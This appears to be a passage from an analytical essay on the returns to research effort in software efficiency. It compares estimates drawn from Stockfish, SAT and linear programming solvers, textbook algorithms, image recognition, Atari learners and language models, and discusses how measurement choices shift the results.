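In one match, Stockfish played a copy of itself that had eight times as long to think, and the copy was 218 points stronger. The formula would convert those 218 points into a factor of 4.6 instead of 8. In other matches, the developers gave version 14 extra time to see how much it needed to match version 17. In ten-second games, it needed about six times as long. In one-minute games, it was still behind with eight times as long, and the developers put the factor needed for equality at 16. In both cases, the formula converts the rating difference between the versions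 into a factor of about three.

The table shows what r would be if each comparison applied to the whole record:

| Comparison | Points per doubling of time | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1% speedup, ten-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| 1% speedup, one-minute games (the conversion used in the fit) | 99 | 0.83 |
| Same version with eight times as long, one-minute games | 73 | 1.1 |
| Version 14 matching version 17, ten-second games | 64 | 1.3 |
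| Version 14 matching version 17, one-minute games | 41 | 2.0 |

None of these conversions can be right for every year, because the value of extra thinking time changes as engines improve. In the fast games, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 33 to 38 points for version 7 but only about 25 for version 15. A fixed conversion therefore understates recent gains relative to early ones and makes progress appear to slow down more than it did, which would raise β and lower r. Refitting with a conversion that changed over time would probably give a higher r, perhaps above 1.

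The comparisons differ partly because extra time has diminishing returns. A commenter on the essay *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* estimates that doubling an engine's computing adds about 300 points when it has very little to work with, but only about 30 points after some ten doublings. An old engine may therefore need vastly more time to catch up with a new one, while a smaller cut in the new engine's time would eliminate its advantage.

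The essay proposes measuring both quantities with matches against the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. One match would test how little computing a modern engine needs to beat Fritz running on 1995 hardware. The other would test how much computing Fritz needs to compete with a modern engine on modern hardware, where the modern engine's design for bigger computers also helps it. Version 17's larger advantage in longer games suggests that some of Stockfish's progress comes from adaptation to bigger computers. Such adaptation would contribute little if AI research continued on a fixed stock of computers, which is a reason not to rely on the highest values in the table.

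### Progress since 2023

Erdil and colleagues downloaded their data in July 2023. Later estimates by Ho and Whitfill cover image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models but not chess. Forecasts such as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* still draw heavily on the 2024 paper. Stockfish's more recent releases provide a rough check on that paper's prediction that progress would slow.

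Version 17 came out 14 months after version 16, and the Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 points. Version 18 followed 17 months later with another gain of up to 46 points, according to its release notes. Under the conversion used in the fit, these gains mean that efficiency grew by at most 27% a year and then at most 23% a year. These rates are about half the earlier average and not far above the 19% a year that would be sustainable under the fitted model if testing kept growing at 23% a year. Version 19 came out later in 2026, and the developers measured a gain of up to 44 points.

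The gains are smaller in the Computer Chess Index, where version 18 is 20 to 44 points above version 16, depending on the test conditions, compared with as much as 92 points when the two official gains are added. One possible reason is that matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate improvements, a concern that also comes up in the discussion of the essay on chess progress. The exaggeration matters less when the conversion to computing time also comes from matches between copies of Stockfish, because it then affects both the measured gain and the conversion.

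The direct comparisons of thinking time, however, show no slowdown. Version 17 appeared a little over three years after version 14, so a sixfold gain between them is 56% a year and a 16-fold gain is 87%. The conversion used in the fit gives only 36%. Whether progress slowed as the model predicted therefore depends on the same uncertain conversion as the estimate of r.

Progress over short periods is also too irregular to settle the question. In August 2025, Uski reported in *Stockfish 5 months progress?* that tests of up to 60,000 games showed no measurable improvement since March. An analyst using only those months would have estimated r at zero. In December, Herson Guier pointed to a gain of more than ten points over the previous month in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025).

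## SAT solvers, linear programming and other classical algorithms

Most software has a less detailed record than Stockfish, and researchers know at best roughly how much faster it became over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for two well-studied kinds of program, and got 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. Both estimates measure efficiency by running time, which is the kind of efficiency the threshold of 1 applies to, but each is based on a single average growth rate.

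A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true, or proves that there are none. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible combinations of values, so the solver has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. A linear programming solver finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, such as the cheapest mix of power stations that meets demand. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of power stations to build, and this usually makes the problem much harder.

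### Contests between old and new solvers

Grace (2013) made an early comparison of software and hardware progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She studied SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed-integer programming and some machine learning, and found that software had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. The sample may be biased towards areas where software improved quickly. AI Impacts, a research project, notes that integer programming attracted attention only after its performance had improved, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

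In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) directly compared progress in hardware and algorithms. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 benchmark problems. The "combined" rows count a problem as solved if any of the three solvers from that period solved it.

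| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, combined | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, combined | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better on average than old software on the new computer, and the combined results were equal. Twenty years of software progress were therefore worth about as much as twenty years of hardware progress on these problems. The contest doesn't show how many times faster software or hardware became. The benefit of new hardware varied a lot between solvers. The oldest, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege went from 37 to 93.

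*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest solver for each problem from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020, running both on the same modern computer. The new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer speed-up corresponds to 22% a year.

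These averages include only problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, which were 56 of the 60 linear programs but only 105 of the 339 integer problems. In the most recent integer benchmark set, 149 of 240 problems were still unsolved after every old solver had run for a day on the modern computer, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Leaving these problems out understates progress, but Koch and colleagues also warn that developers have tuned recent solvers to the benchmark problems, which overstates it.

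Including the unsolved problems doesn't improve the average, because the result then depends on an arbitrary time limit. If analysts stop the solvers after an hour and count each failure as one hour, the speed-up for integer problems is 37. With a 24-hour limit, it is 335. If they also count each failure as 100 times the limit, it is 8,125. Replacing 50 with 8,125 would multiply r by 2.3 without any change in the software.

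### Updating on one growth rate

Because they had so little data, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian updating with deliberately broad priors (the probabilities assigned to each parameter value in advance). For both β and λ, they used a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows only positive values, puts half its weight below 1 and has a very long tail. A fraction p of the distribution lies below tan(πp/2), so its central 90% runs from 0.08 to 12.7. The resulting prior for r, which is λ/β, has a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5 and a median of 1, so before any data r was as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

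For linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation of efficiency, the ninefold speed-up, which they assigned to 1998–2018. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They then used a version of the Jones law with random fluctuations to calculate the probability of a ninefold speed-up under each combination of parameters.

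One observation can narrow such a broad prior because most of the prior's range implies speedups far from the one observed. The growth-ratio estimate for linear programming is 1.5, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 7% a year. With steady growth at that rate, an r at the bottom of the prior's 90% interval would have made solvers about 4% faster in twenty years, and an r at the top would have made them more than 10^23 times faster. Both are far from the observed factor of nine, so the extreme values lose most of their weight.

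| | Median r | 90% interval | Growth-ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.0 | 0.03–37.5 | – |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

The update for linear programming removed extreme values but hardly changed the probability that r exceeds 1. The update for SAT solvers raised that probability to more than 95%, provided the growth rate is right.

λ and β are hard to estimate separately from a single growth rate. The median λ for SAT solvers is 2.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 11.3. Taken literally, the median means that doubling the number of researchers would more than quadruple the speed of progress, which is hard to believe.

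The narrowing also depends on an assumption about θ, the scale constant in the Jones law. With a suitable θ, almost any r could produce a ninefold speed-up. To restrict θ, Erdil and colleagues centred the prior on histories in which efficiency initially grows r times as fast as effort, as it would in steady growth. They acknowledge that this choice matters a good deal. If observed progress is much slower than the assumed initial pace, the method tends to produce a lower estimate of r, with diminishing returns accounting for the difference.

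### Why one observation can't test the model

A ninefold speed-up is equally compatible with a model in which solvers improve by 12% a year no matter how many people work on them. The method cannot distinguish that model from the Jones law, because it uses its only observation to fit the law. The 90% intervals therefore describe the uncertainty about r assuming that the Jones law is right and the number of authors is a good measure of effort. Epoch AI gives this limitation as a reason to put more weight on the Stockfish estimate, for which the data allowed some tests.

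Older results on linear programming provide a rough check. Koch and colleagues cite studies of the commercial solver CPLEX that attribute a roughly thousandfold speed-up between 1987 and 2001 to better algorithms. That is about ten doublings in 14 years, and about three more followed in the next twenty. Suppose λ is 1 and the number of authors grew by 7% a year throughout. The Jones law then fits both speed-ups only if r is about 1.2 and the field had accumulated about a month's worth of research by 1987, though mathematicians had been working on linear programming since the 1940s.

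The studies used different test problems, and the older one followed a single company's product, so the comparison doesn't refute the law. But it suggests that a smooth curve through author counts misses something important. The 1990s may have brought a batch of unusually productive ideas. Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress in linear programming since then as quite limited.

### The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers

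A more basic problem with the SAT estimate is that Fichte and colleagues reported numbers of problems solved, not a growth rate. Erdil and colleagues inferred the growth rate from a sentence in the abstract of Fichte and colleagues' paper, which says that algorithmic progress had "at least as much impact as the progress on the hardware side". They assumed that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years, following Moore's law, and gave SAT solvers the same doubling time.

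The contest supports the inference from hardware to software reasonably well, since both kinds of progress had similar effects on the number of problems solved. The assumption about hardware is much weaker, because a solver that runs on one processor core can't use most of the transistors added since 2005. A two-year doubling time implies a gain of about 1,450-fold over 21 years.

Koch and colleagues measured how much faster computers became at running solvers. They ran an old version of CPLEX on both a modern desktop computer and a Pentium III, the kind of processor in the SAT contest's 1999 computer. On 33 linear programs, the modern computer was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to 47 times. In a different test, on network flow problems, it was 20 times faster on average.

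A factor of 20 over twenty years corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 years. If SAT solvers gained as much from hardware as CPLEX did, and software matched that gain, the growth-ratio estimate for SAT falls from 4.2 to 1.8. The hardware gain may differ because SAT solvers depend heavily on memory and caches. But a measured speed-up on similar machines is a better basis for the estimate than a trend in transistor counts, and using it removes most of the apparent gap between SAT solvers and linear programming.

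### Which speed-up to use for linear programming

Erdil and colleagues used the ninefold speed-up for linear programming rather than the 50-fold speed-up for integer problems. Either choice is defensible. The papers they counted are about linear programming, but many people who work on it also work on integer problems, and integer solvers solve long series of linear programs. A 50-fold gain contains 1.8 times as many doublings as a ninefold gain, so using it would raise the estimate of r by roughly three quarters, from 1.1 to about 1.9.

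Other studies report much faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 integer problems on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate that integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware improvements. The table shows the growth-ratio estimates that follow from each figure, assuming the number of authors grew at the constant rates implied by the original estimates (about 8% a year for SAT and 7% for linear programming).

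| Measure of progress | Continuous growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, assuming Moore's law | 35% | 4.2 |
| SAT, assuming the hardware speed-up measured with CPLEX | 15% | 1.8 |
| Linear programming, 9-fold in 20 years | 11% | 1.5 |
| Integer programming, 50-fold in 20 years | 20% | 2.7 |
| Integer programming, 780,000-fold in 24 years | 57% | 7.8 |
| Integer programming, doubling every 13 months | 64% | 8.8 |

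Hernandez and Brown discuss their integer benchmark under the heading of linear programming, so a forecaster who took "the linear programming trend" from their paper would get an r almost six times as high as one who took it from Koch and colleagues.

The different periods explain only part of the gap. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of CPLEX versions from 1991 and 2007, in which the newer version was on average 68 times faster on integer problems. To reach 780,000 by 2015, solvers would have had to become more than 11,000 times faster in the next eight years. That is incompatible with a 50-fold gain over two decades. Much of the disagreement probably comes from hard problems. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the test problems within its time limit, so any average depends on an assumption about the rest.

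Solvers have also sped up more on large problems than on small ones. Between 1997 and 2001, linear programming in CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average, but more than 20 times faster for models with over 500,000 rows. An r estimated from average problems can't be applied to the largest ones, and vice versa.

### Authors as a measure of effort

Author counts are available for almost any field, and they include people outside the leading companies. Academic work feeds into practical software. Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law, Algorithms Drive Technology Forward* (2021) describes a stock of algorithms, many from research papers, that all programmers can use.

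But counting authors is a poor way to count the people who make commercial solvers faster. The count may include a hospital researcher who uses linear programming to schedule nurses, but it leaves out an engineer who spends ten years improving CPLEX without publishing. Koch and colleagues couldn't determine which features companies had added to their solvers. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists recent products from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, some of which rank among the best in public benchmarks. It is unclear how much of the work behind them appears in OpenAlex.

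This mismatch affects r only if it changes the growth rate. If effort on the solvers themselves grew by 4% a year instead of 7%, the growth-ratio estimate for linear programming would rise from 1.5 to 2.7, and if it grew by 11%, the estimate would fall to 1. Erdil and colleagues say that their results are sensitive to the choice of measure and that they have too little data to choose one in a more principled way.

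The speed-up also combines the effects of researchers' work and growing computing power. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that faster computers let researchers explore ideas that previously took too much computation to try. Solvers that run on GPUs may be an example from after the period that Koch and colleagues studied. In 2020, they knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. Researchers have since written linear programming solvers for GPUs, including cuPDLP and cuPDLPx, both cited in *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026).

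### A hundred families of algorithms

Researchers chose SAT and linear programming partly because progress on them was visible. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took a broader sample. They identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family consists of all the methods for solving the same problem exactly. They then calculated how much each new algorithm reduced the number of steps in the worst case.

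The problem of finding which run of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum illustrates the method. The first algorithm, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the length of the list. By 1982, researchers had reduced this to n. The improvement is a factor of n², or a trillion for a list of a million numbers. Averaged over the 42 years to 2019, this is 93% a year, although all of it happened in the first five. The same discoveries average 39% a year for a list of a thousand numbers and 168% a year for a list of a billion.

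Across 110 families with comparable data, the median rate of improvement was 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new algorithm replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so most of these annual rates average one or two discoveries over decades.

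Counting steps ignores constant factors, so it would miss that a new algorithm needs ten times as much work for each step. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps and found that constant factors had almost no effect. One exception is matrix multiplication, where the asymptotically fastest known methods have such large constants that nobody uses them. The study also leaves out approximate algorithms, parallel computing and savings in memory, so it misses many of the improvements that sped up the solvers Koch and colleagues studied.

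### An r of 4 for algorithms in general

Eth and Davidson used the median to estimate r in their Forethought report. They chose the figure of 28% a year, for problems of size one billion, because AI usually involves very large datasets. To measure effort, they used US data from 1970 to 2014, when the number of programming jobs rose about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. They put the growth of all three at around 7% a year, and 28 divided by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise readers to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

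Converting the 28% compound annual rate to a continuous rate of about 25% lowers r to 3.5. Problem size matters much more. With the same 7% growth in effort, the median rate for problems of size one million gives an r of 2.0, and the median for size one thousand gives 0.8. Problem size therefore determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on, even though the researchers and their discoveries are the same. No single size is correct for AI software, which has no obvious equivalent of n.

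The periods don't match either. Sherry and Thompson averaged progress over the years since 1940, or since the first algorithm in the family if that came later, while the data on jobs and degrees begin in 1970. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Progress since 1970 was therefore probably slower than the long-run average, which would make r lower.

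More importantly, the people counted may not have been improving these algorithms at all. Most programmers write and maintain applications. Very few computer science graduates try to reduce the worst-case running time of a textbook algorithm, and many of those researchers are at universities outside the United States. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that approximate algorithms may have drawn researchers away from exact ones. So the effort behind these 113 families could have grown much more slowly than 7% a year, or even shrunk, while the number of programmers rose 12-fold. If it grew by 3% a year, r would be about 8, and if it didn't grow, r would be meaningless.

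Some algorithm families had also reached the theoretical optimum, after which further research could not improve them by this measure. Their later years lower the average growth rate, even though nobody had a reason to keep working on them. Dividing the typical family's progress by the growth of the whole profession can't distinguish these cases from problems that researchers kept working on without success.

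## Image recognition and Atari-playing networks

People write solvers and textbook algorithms by hand, but neural networks, like most modern AI systems, learn from data. The earliest estimates of r for machine learning come from networks that recognise objects in photographs and networks that play Atari video games. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) and 1.6 for Atari (0.5 to 3.7). The image recognition records run from 2012 to 2022 and the Atari records from 2015 to 2019, so they mostly describe the field before language models dominated it. Widely cited forecasts of AI progress still start from the image recognition estimate of 1.4.

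### Matching a network from 2012

One way to measure progress is to fix a level of performance and see how much less computing each new design needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI) applies this method to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The target is the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five top-ranked labels included the right one for 79.1% of the test images.

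Researchers trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one matched AlexNet's performance. They calculated the computing used by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so training efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

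The result depends somewhat on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. For the later networks, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that makes a network's adjustments smaller as training goes on. This often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. When they set the higher accuracy of ResNet-50 as the target, they found that efficiency rose tenfold over four years, doubling every 17 months.

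This method can measure savings only after some system has reached the target. It leaves out any savings from AlexNet's design, although earlier designs might have needed vastly more computing to perform as well. Hernandez and Brown therefore think their figure understates progress.

### Fitting one curve to many networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did not fix a target. They collected published results for more than 100 networks and fitted a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its training computing, its number of training images and its year:

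P = σ(C) · σ(D)

Here P is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with its first guess, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is effective computing on a logarithmic scale:

C = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(computing)

D, the effective data, has the same form but uses the number of training images instead of computing. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, extra computing helps little if a network has too few images.

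One year of progress raises C by α_year, and a doubling of computing raises it by α_compute · ln 2. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of doublings that a year of progress is equivalent to. The best fit has α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154, which gives 1.5 doublings a year, or one every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled versions of the data, the doubling time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months.

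The formula assumes that progress was equally fast every year. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this because they had too little data, most of it from later years, to tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down. The fit yields a single growth rate and can't show whether improvements became harder to find.

### Why one study found 16 months and the other nine

The interval from 4 to 25 months includes 16, so the studies may not conflict, but Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two reasons for the difference.

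One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. An old design can reach a low accuracy with a moderate amount of extra computing, so a better design doesn't save much. But the old design may never reach a high accuracy, however much computing it gets, and the measured saving then has no limit. In the fitted model, the computing needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% first-guess accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 0.7 months for 88%.

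These figures suggest that the easy target explains little of the gap. AlexNet's first guess was right for about 63% of images, and the model still gives a halving time of under eight months for a target near that level. Hernandez and Brown also found almost the same doubling time for AlexNet and ResNet-50. The choice of target changes the estimate a lot only when the target is close to the best accuracy networks can reach.

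The other suggested reason is better software for running networks on GPUs. Hernandez and Brown trained both old and new networks with modern software, so their comparison excludes software improvements. But faster software doesn't reduce the number of operations, which is what both studies try to measure. Better software would matter only for networks whose computing Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from training time, often by assuming that chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If newer software kept chips busier than that, the later networks used more computing than estimated, and the fit overstates progress.

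The way researchers tune networks may also matter. They design networks for the highest final accuracy, and after 2012 they had little reason to reach AlexNet's level with less compute. Hernandez and Brown did very little tuning, and say that more could only have increased the reduction in compute they measured.

### Progress when hardware is fixed

The slower estimate is probably the better guide for a forecast in which hardware stays fixed. Researchers' computing power grew between 2012 and 2022, so they could adopt designs that work well only in large training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy with the Vision Transformer, a design behind some of the most accurate networks in their data. A miniature version performed poorly when he gave it only as much computing as a network from 1989 had used.

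A curve fitted to published networks counts a design as progress even when the design depends on larger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few of these scale-dependent changes might account for much of the measured efficiency gain in AI. If hardware stopped growing, researchers could no longer gain by moving to a scale for which nobody had yet designed algorithms.

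Some progress does not require extra computing or data. Karpathy also cut the 1989 network's error rate by more than half just by adding modern techniques to it.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* prefers the 16-month figure for this purpose because fixing the level of performance excludes designs that help only at large scale. But the study isn't an exact match for fixed hardware. Its training runs became 44 times smaller as efficiency rose 44-fold, whereas a developer with fixed hardware would keep its runs the same size and use the gain to train better systems. The study misses any design that helps at the original size but not in a much smaller run, so the right doubling time for fixed hardware may lie between 9 and 16 months.

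### How much play an Atari network needs

Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measures how much experience such systems need. It defines efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of video frames a system must play through to reach a given score.

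Dorner's main target was the median score, relative to a human player, that a 2015 network called DQN achieved on 57 Atari games. He used training curves in published papers to find how many frames each system had needed to reach that score, without rerunning any systems. He then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at each publication date and found that efficiency doubled every 11 months. With the scores of three later and mostly stronger networks as targets, the doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months.

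Progress was less steady than these figures suggest, and it almost stopped in 2016. For the target with the 18-month doubling time, the record changed only once in three years, so a single misread curve could have distorted the result. Some later gains came from a change in priorities rather than from new ideas. For example, a 2017 system became more than ten times as efficient when researchers retuned it to learn from very little play.

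Data efficiency also has a limit. Dorner found a doubling time of five months for a simulated walking task, and calculated that if this trend continued, a system would learn the task from a single frame within six and a half years. The returns to research on data efficiency must therefore eventually fall a lot, at least on tasks that systems already learn quickly.

### From doubling times to r

Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate for each field, so they used the same Bayesian method as for SAT solvers and linear programming. They used a doubling time of 9 months for image recognition and 11 months for Atari, and again measured effort by the number of authors in OpenAlex. Half of the probability for r lies between 1.2 and 1.6 for image recognition, and between 1.1 and 2.0 for Atari. The probability that r is above 1 is more than 75% in both fields.

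These intervals are too narrow, because the method treats the doubling times as known. The 95% interval for the image-recognition doubling time runs from about 4 to 25 months. With the same growth in effort, the growth-ratio estimate of r would be over 3 for a doubling time of 4 months and about 0.5 for one of 25 months. For Atari, Erdil and colleagues used the doubling time for the DQN target. The other three targets would give growth-ratio estimates of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0.

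Forecasters have given the image-recognition figure a lot of weight. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson considered it more relevant to advanced AI than the estimates for chess, Atari, SAT solvers or linear programming. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the work behind it "the best quality data on this question" and adjusts the 1.4 in several steps to reach its own estimate. Image recognition is closer to modern AI than chess engines are, but there are far fewer data. The Stockfish estimate used 255 measurements of efficiency, which at least made it possible to test whether effort mattered.

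### Who was improving image recognition

The count of authors is the weakest part of the estimate. Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published papers that OpenAlex tags with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). The growth-ratio estimate with this count is 1.45. A nine-month doubling time is a continuous growth rate of 92% a year, so the number of authors must have grown at a continuous rate of 64% a year, or 89% compounded annually.

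At that rate, the number rises almost 600-fold in ten years. If 12,000 people published such papers in 2022, only about 20 did in 2012. Rapid growth is unsurprising, since few people used deep learning for vision in 2012. But many of the new authors must have been experienced vision researchers who switched to neural networks, and the count leaves out the knowledge they had before they switched. Many others probably applied existing networks to problems such as reading medical scans, without making training any more efficient.

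The count also leaves out people who helped. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain mainly to techniques such as batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They describe these techniques as relatively independent of the task, so researchers working on speech or language could have contributed to progress in image recognition.

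Investment in AI companies through private funding, public offerings and acquisitions is a broader measure of effort. It rose from $12 billion in 2012 to $63 billion in 2018, or 28% a year, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite. The table also includes a purely illustrative field that grows by 15% a year.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | r with 9-month doubling | r with 16-month doubling |
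|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on both computer vision and deep learning | 64% | 1.45 | 0.8 |
| Investment in AI companies | 28% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Illustrative broad field | 15% | 6.2 | 3.5 |

Investment is a poor measure of research because much of the money pays for sales and computers. The 15% also isn't based on data. But the table shows that the efficiency record alone is weak evidence about r, since the same ten years of progress are compatible with returns slightly below the threshold and with returns as high as those for transistors.

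The narrow count probably overstates the growth of relevant effort, which suggests that r was higher than 1.45. But because effort grew so quickly by this count, the stock of earlier research hardly affects the estimate. The growth-ratio estimate assumes that this stock equals about a year and a half of research at the 2012 level, and changing this to five years raises r only to 1.8.

For Atari, Erdil and colleagues counted everyone who had published on reinforcement learning, a much broader group than the people trying to make Atari systems learn from fewer frames. The growth-ratio estimate of 1.66 implies that this group grew by 46% a year. The gap between 1.4 and 1.6 may be due only to the different breadth of the two counts.

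### Training, running and data efficiency

The image-recognition estimate concerns training efficiency, while the Atari estimate concerns data efficiency, or how few examples a system needs in order to learn. Neither measures running (or runtime) efficiency, as the Stockfish estimate does. Hernandez and Brown split the savings of several networks over AlexNet in a way that shows how far apart training and running efficiency can be:

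| Network | Reduction in passes through the images | Reduction in computing per pass | Reduction in training computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | 0.38-fold (an increase) | 4.3-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22-fold | 2-fold | 44-fold |

Training EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's level of performance took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet. Most of the saving came from making fewer passes over the training data, which doesn't make the trained network more efficient to run. At that level, running EfficientNet-b0 takes about half as much compute per image as running AlexNet.

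A network that makes fewer passes over its training images may also still need just as many different images. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms increased the effective amount of data by 38% a year, but the 95% interval runs from −47% to 134%. Their data can't show whether networks came to need smaller collections of images.

Developers can sometimes gain data efficiency by using more computing. One of the retuned Atari systems that Dorner describes used 32 times as much computing per frame. If such a system learned from a tenth of the frames, its data efficiency would rise tenfold, but its training efficiency would fall because training would take about three times as much computing as before. Dorner notes that most of the improvements he studied added much less computing than this.

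The threshold of r = 1 strictly applies only to running efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can run. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 of them. If running efficiency doubles, it can run 2,000. If data efficiency doubles, each researcher can learn a new task from half as many examples, which may make it more useful, but the data centre still runs 1,000. If training efficiency doubles, the developer can train an equally good system with half as much computation, but the data centre can run more copies only if the new system also needs less computation to run.

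Algorithms that make a network more efficient to train often make it somewhat more efficient to run as well. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the network's size times the amount of data it processes, while the computing needed to run it depends mainly on size. If a better algorithm halves both the size and the data required, training takes a quarter of the computing and running takes half. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency. An r of 1.4 for training then corresponds to an r between 0.7 and 1.4 for running.

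Hernandez and Brown also measured running efficiency directly in two cases. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with one-eighteenth of the computing per image, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. Running efficiency at ResNet-50's accuracy doubled every 13 months. Combined with the narrow count of authors, these rates give r values of 0.9 and 1.0, very close to the threshold. If effort instead grew by 15% a year, both values would be around 4.

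## Language models

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, are the systems most likely to carry out automated AI research, so they are a more relevant case than image recognition or chess. Most studies find that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level falls several-fold every year, but the estimates Epoch AI has collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The research effort behind these gains is also hard to measure, because much of it now happens inside companies that publish little.

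### Estimates of the yearly gain

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They studied pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which later writers round to three.

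The formula assumes that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Ho has since called this clearly false in his essay for Epoch AI. If laboratories with better software also train larger models, the fit can't separate the effect of software from the effect of model size. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

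A newer study covers a wider range of abilities. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best reproduced the actual results. They then assumed that

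C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computing, k is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. Models of the same generation share their algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come mainly from computing. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, which corresponds to a gain of exp(1.77), or about sixfold, a year.

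This figure depends heavily on k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Following the models with the best software instead of the most capable models gives a gain of about ninefold.

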